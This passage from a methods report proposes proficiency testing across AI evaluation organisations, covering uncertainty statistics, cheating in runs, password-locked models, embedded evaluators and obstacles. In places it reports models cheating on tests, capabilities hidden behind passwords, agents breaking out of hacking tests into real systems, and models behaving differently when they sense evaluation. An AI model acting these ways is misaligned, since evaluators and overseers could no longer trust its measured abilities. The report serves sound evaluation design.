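
Singapore and Korea treated unfinished runs differently, which made some of their results hard to compare, so the coordinator has to set one rule in advance. The rule should depend on the cause. If the connection or the harness breaks, the evaluator repeats the run up to three times and reports how many runs never finished. If the model reaches the agreed token or time limit, or cheats, the run counts as a failure. The coordinator publishes scores with and without counting cheating as failure, since this choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The coordinator should also use the same method to search all the logs for cheating.

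The rule should also state the time limit. Sarkar's software got no successful reply from one DeepSeek model in 27 logged attempts. The software's own time limit is the most likely reason, but the model has since been retired, so nobody can check.

### Which uncertainty to state

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the statistical guidance NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

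Generalized accuracy can have a much larger uncertainty than benchmark accuracy because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 200 tasks, never solves 60 and solves the other 60 half the time, and an evaluator runs each task five times. The expected score is 55 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.1 for generalized accuracy.

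In the shared-harness and own-harness tiers, all the evaluators use the same tasks, so their scores should be compared using the smaller uncertainty. If one evaluator reports 55 per cent and another 61, uncertainties of 0.9 points give an En score of 2.4, far above the limit of 1. Uncertainties of 3.1 points give a score of 0.7, and the disagreement would look like chance. The larger uncertainty is appropriate in the free-method tier, where each evaluator picks its own tasks.

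Evaluators should also state how far they think their harness might be from the best one available. Few could do this well at first, but they would learn from the round how far off their estimates were.

### More evaluators, not more runs

If s_L is the standard deviation between evaluators, s_r is the standard deviation of a single complete run of the test and n is the number of runs, an evaluator's average score has the variance

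s_L² + s_r² / n

Suppose the standard deviation between evaluators, s_L, is 5 points and the standard deviation between repeated runs by one evaluator, s_r, is 3. The standard deviation of an evaluator's score is then 5.8 points with one run, 5.1 with ten and 5.01 with a hundred. The average of five evaluators with ten runs each has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points. The average of ten evaluators with one run each has a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points and takes a fifth as many runs.

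Measuring s_L itself also takes many evaluators. With k evaluators, whose scores follow a normal distribution and have little repeat scatter, the relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(2(k − 1))

| Evaluators | Relative error of s_L | 95% interval if the estimate is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 3.0 to 14.4 |
| 10 | 24% | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| 30 | 13% | 4.0 to 6.7 |

The relative error of the variance, s_L², is twice that of s_L. Elicitation gaps only lower scores, so the real distribution is probably lopsided, which would make the estimates less certain than the table suggests.

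The network has ten members, so even a round with all of them would leave a relative error of 24 per cent. Including independent organisations and developers could bring the number of participants closer to 30. Having the same ten evaluators test four models would reduce the error to about 12 per cent if each evaluator's bias changed from one model to the next. But a harness that cuts off long answers does so with every model, so the coordinator would learn more from the extra rounds about those ten evaluators than about evaluators in general.

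### Finding an assigned value

In the shared-harness tier, the procedure defines the quantity being measured, so the coordinator can run its own harness 20 times and use the average as the assigned value, as long as a second team installs the harness separately to catch mistakes.

In the own-harness tier, elicitation gaps lower the mean score. Instead of using the mean, the coordinator could take the highest-scoring harness, check its logs for cheating and use its score from a repeat run. This gives the best demonstrated score, though a harness that nobody submitted might score higher.

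For risk assessment, the coordinator could instead count every task that at least one harness solves on both a first and a repeat run. If two evaluators' harnesses each solve a different half of the tasks, the combined score is 100 per cent. An attacker who can try both harnesses might achieve that, but an ordinary user with one harness would solve only half the tasks.

The own-harness result can then serve as the assigned value for the free-method tier, because the coordinator's hidden tasks are a sample of the kind described in the question and the evaluators have already submitted their estimates. If the best harness solves 60 per cent of the tasks, an estimate of 30 per cent was poor. The score should include an allowance for the choice of tasks, about 3 points in the earlier example.

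Food chemists can avoid these problems by weighing a known amount of sugar into a sample. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is a program that looks like a model to the harness but returns prewritten answers, exactly 70 per cent of them right. Some answers would be very long and others would state the result in an unusual way, but every evaluator should report 70 per cent. Such a program could have exposed the fault behind Singapore's low maths score in the network's first exercise. It would cost almost nothing, but it cannot test elicitation.

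A coordinator can test how well evaluators elicit a model's abilities by using a password-locked model, which is a capable model trained to answer like a weak one unless the prompt contains a secret password. The coordinator measures the model's score with the password, say 62 per cent, and gives the model to evaluators who do not know the password. An evaluator that reports 45 per cent has an elicitation gap of 17 points. That gap may not match the evaluator's gap on ordinary models, because an ability that training has hidden may be easier or harder to bring out than one that a poor harness leaves unused. Processed blood samples have a similar weakness in medicine, since they may not behave like fresh patient samples.

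### Rules that already exist

Most current guidance is meant to help individual evaluators do their own work well. The network's best-practice document of July 2026 covers automated tests but not agent tests or the interpretation of results. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on which NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both documents cover choosing a test, running it and keeping records. Evaluators who followed them would find a round robin much easier to join, but they could still get different scores.

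The EU's code goes further by setting requirements for the developers who sign it. According to the network, one appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible, which the shared-harness tier would test directly by having other people repeat the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that signatories must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer can hardly show this without comparing its elicitation with other people's, which is the purpose of the own-harness tier.

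The code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The European Commission has been able to request access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power to make a developer supply a snapshot for a comparison.

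### Embedded evaluators

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September that Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

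Embedded evaluators could solve the access problem. Three organisations working inside one company could test the same snapshot without its files leaving the company. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could link a round at one to a round at the other, as institute L linked two comparisons of weights. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two of them at once, which would prevent such a link.

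Working inside the company also makes it harder to keep results independent. Evaluators who talk to the developer's staff every day will probably learn the developer's score, so they should submit their own results first. Financial ties are another concern. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

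### Obstacles

Developers will not send the files of an unreleased model to ten organisations. Every evaluator could instead connect to one frozen copy, but the developer would then control the item under test. The probe questions guard against accidental changes, but a determined developer could recognise them and treat them differently. The first round should therefore use an open-weight model, as the network's first exercise did.

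A developer may also refuse because the result could embarrass it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic says that returning evaluators now decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information. Before the round, the coordinator should get the developer to agree that scores and uncertainties are not confidential.

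The coordinator also needs to be independent of governments. CAISI, an obvious participant, is part of NIST, so another part of NIST would be an awkward coordinator, and a Chinese developer might object to any American coordinator. An organisation that already runs proficiency tests in another field would know how to keep results sealed, but it would have to hire people who understand AI.

Tests of dangerous abilities create security risks. A leaked set of biology tasks could help someone cause harm, and each organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. AI agents have also broken out of hacking tests into real companies' systems. For such tasks, the evaluators could send their harnesses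 to the coordinator, which would run them in one secure environment. The comparison would then leave out differences in installation, but those are probably the smallest.

Computing costs are manageable. UK AISI's long hacking tasks average about $10 an attempt. At that price, each evaluator would spend $5,000 per tier to attempt 100 tasks five times each, so ten evaluators would spend $100,000 on the shared-harness and own-harness tiers together. Staff time would probably cost more, because each evaluator has to adapt its harness to new tasks. Cutting the attempts from five to two would save $60,000 and, according to the variance formula, add little to the uncertainty about the spread between evaluators.

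A model may become unavailable before the round ends. Four of the eight models Sarkar tested were no longer available through the same service ten weeks later. The coordinator can keep the round to about a month and have the developer promise to preserve the snapshot until the evaluators have investigated any disagreements. If the model is open-weight, the coordinator can keep its own copy.

Evaluators may recognise a code-named model from its style, but knowing its published scores helps little if the tasks are new. A model that recognises a test is a harder problem. The network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated, and that it may do so without mentioning the evaluation. If one harness looks more like a test than another, recognition would be a further source of disagreement between evaluators. The coordinator can build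 tasks from real work and count how often the model mentions being tested under each harness, but it cannot count the cases in which the model gives no sign. If all the harnesses look equally artificial, the effect will be the same for every evaluator, and comparing their scores will not reveal it.
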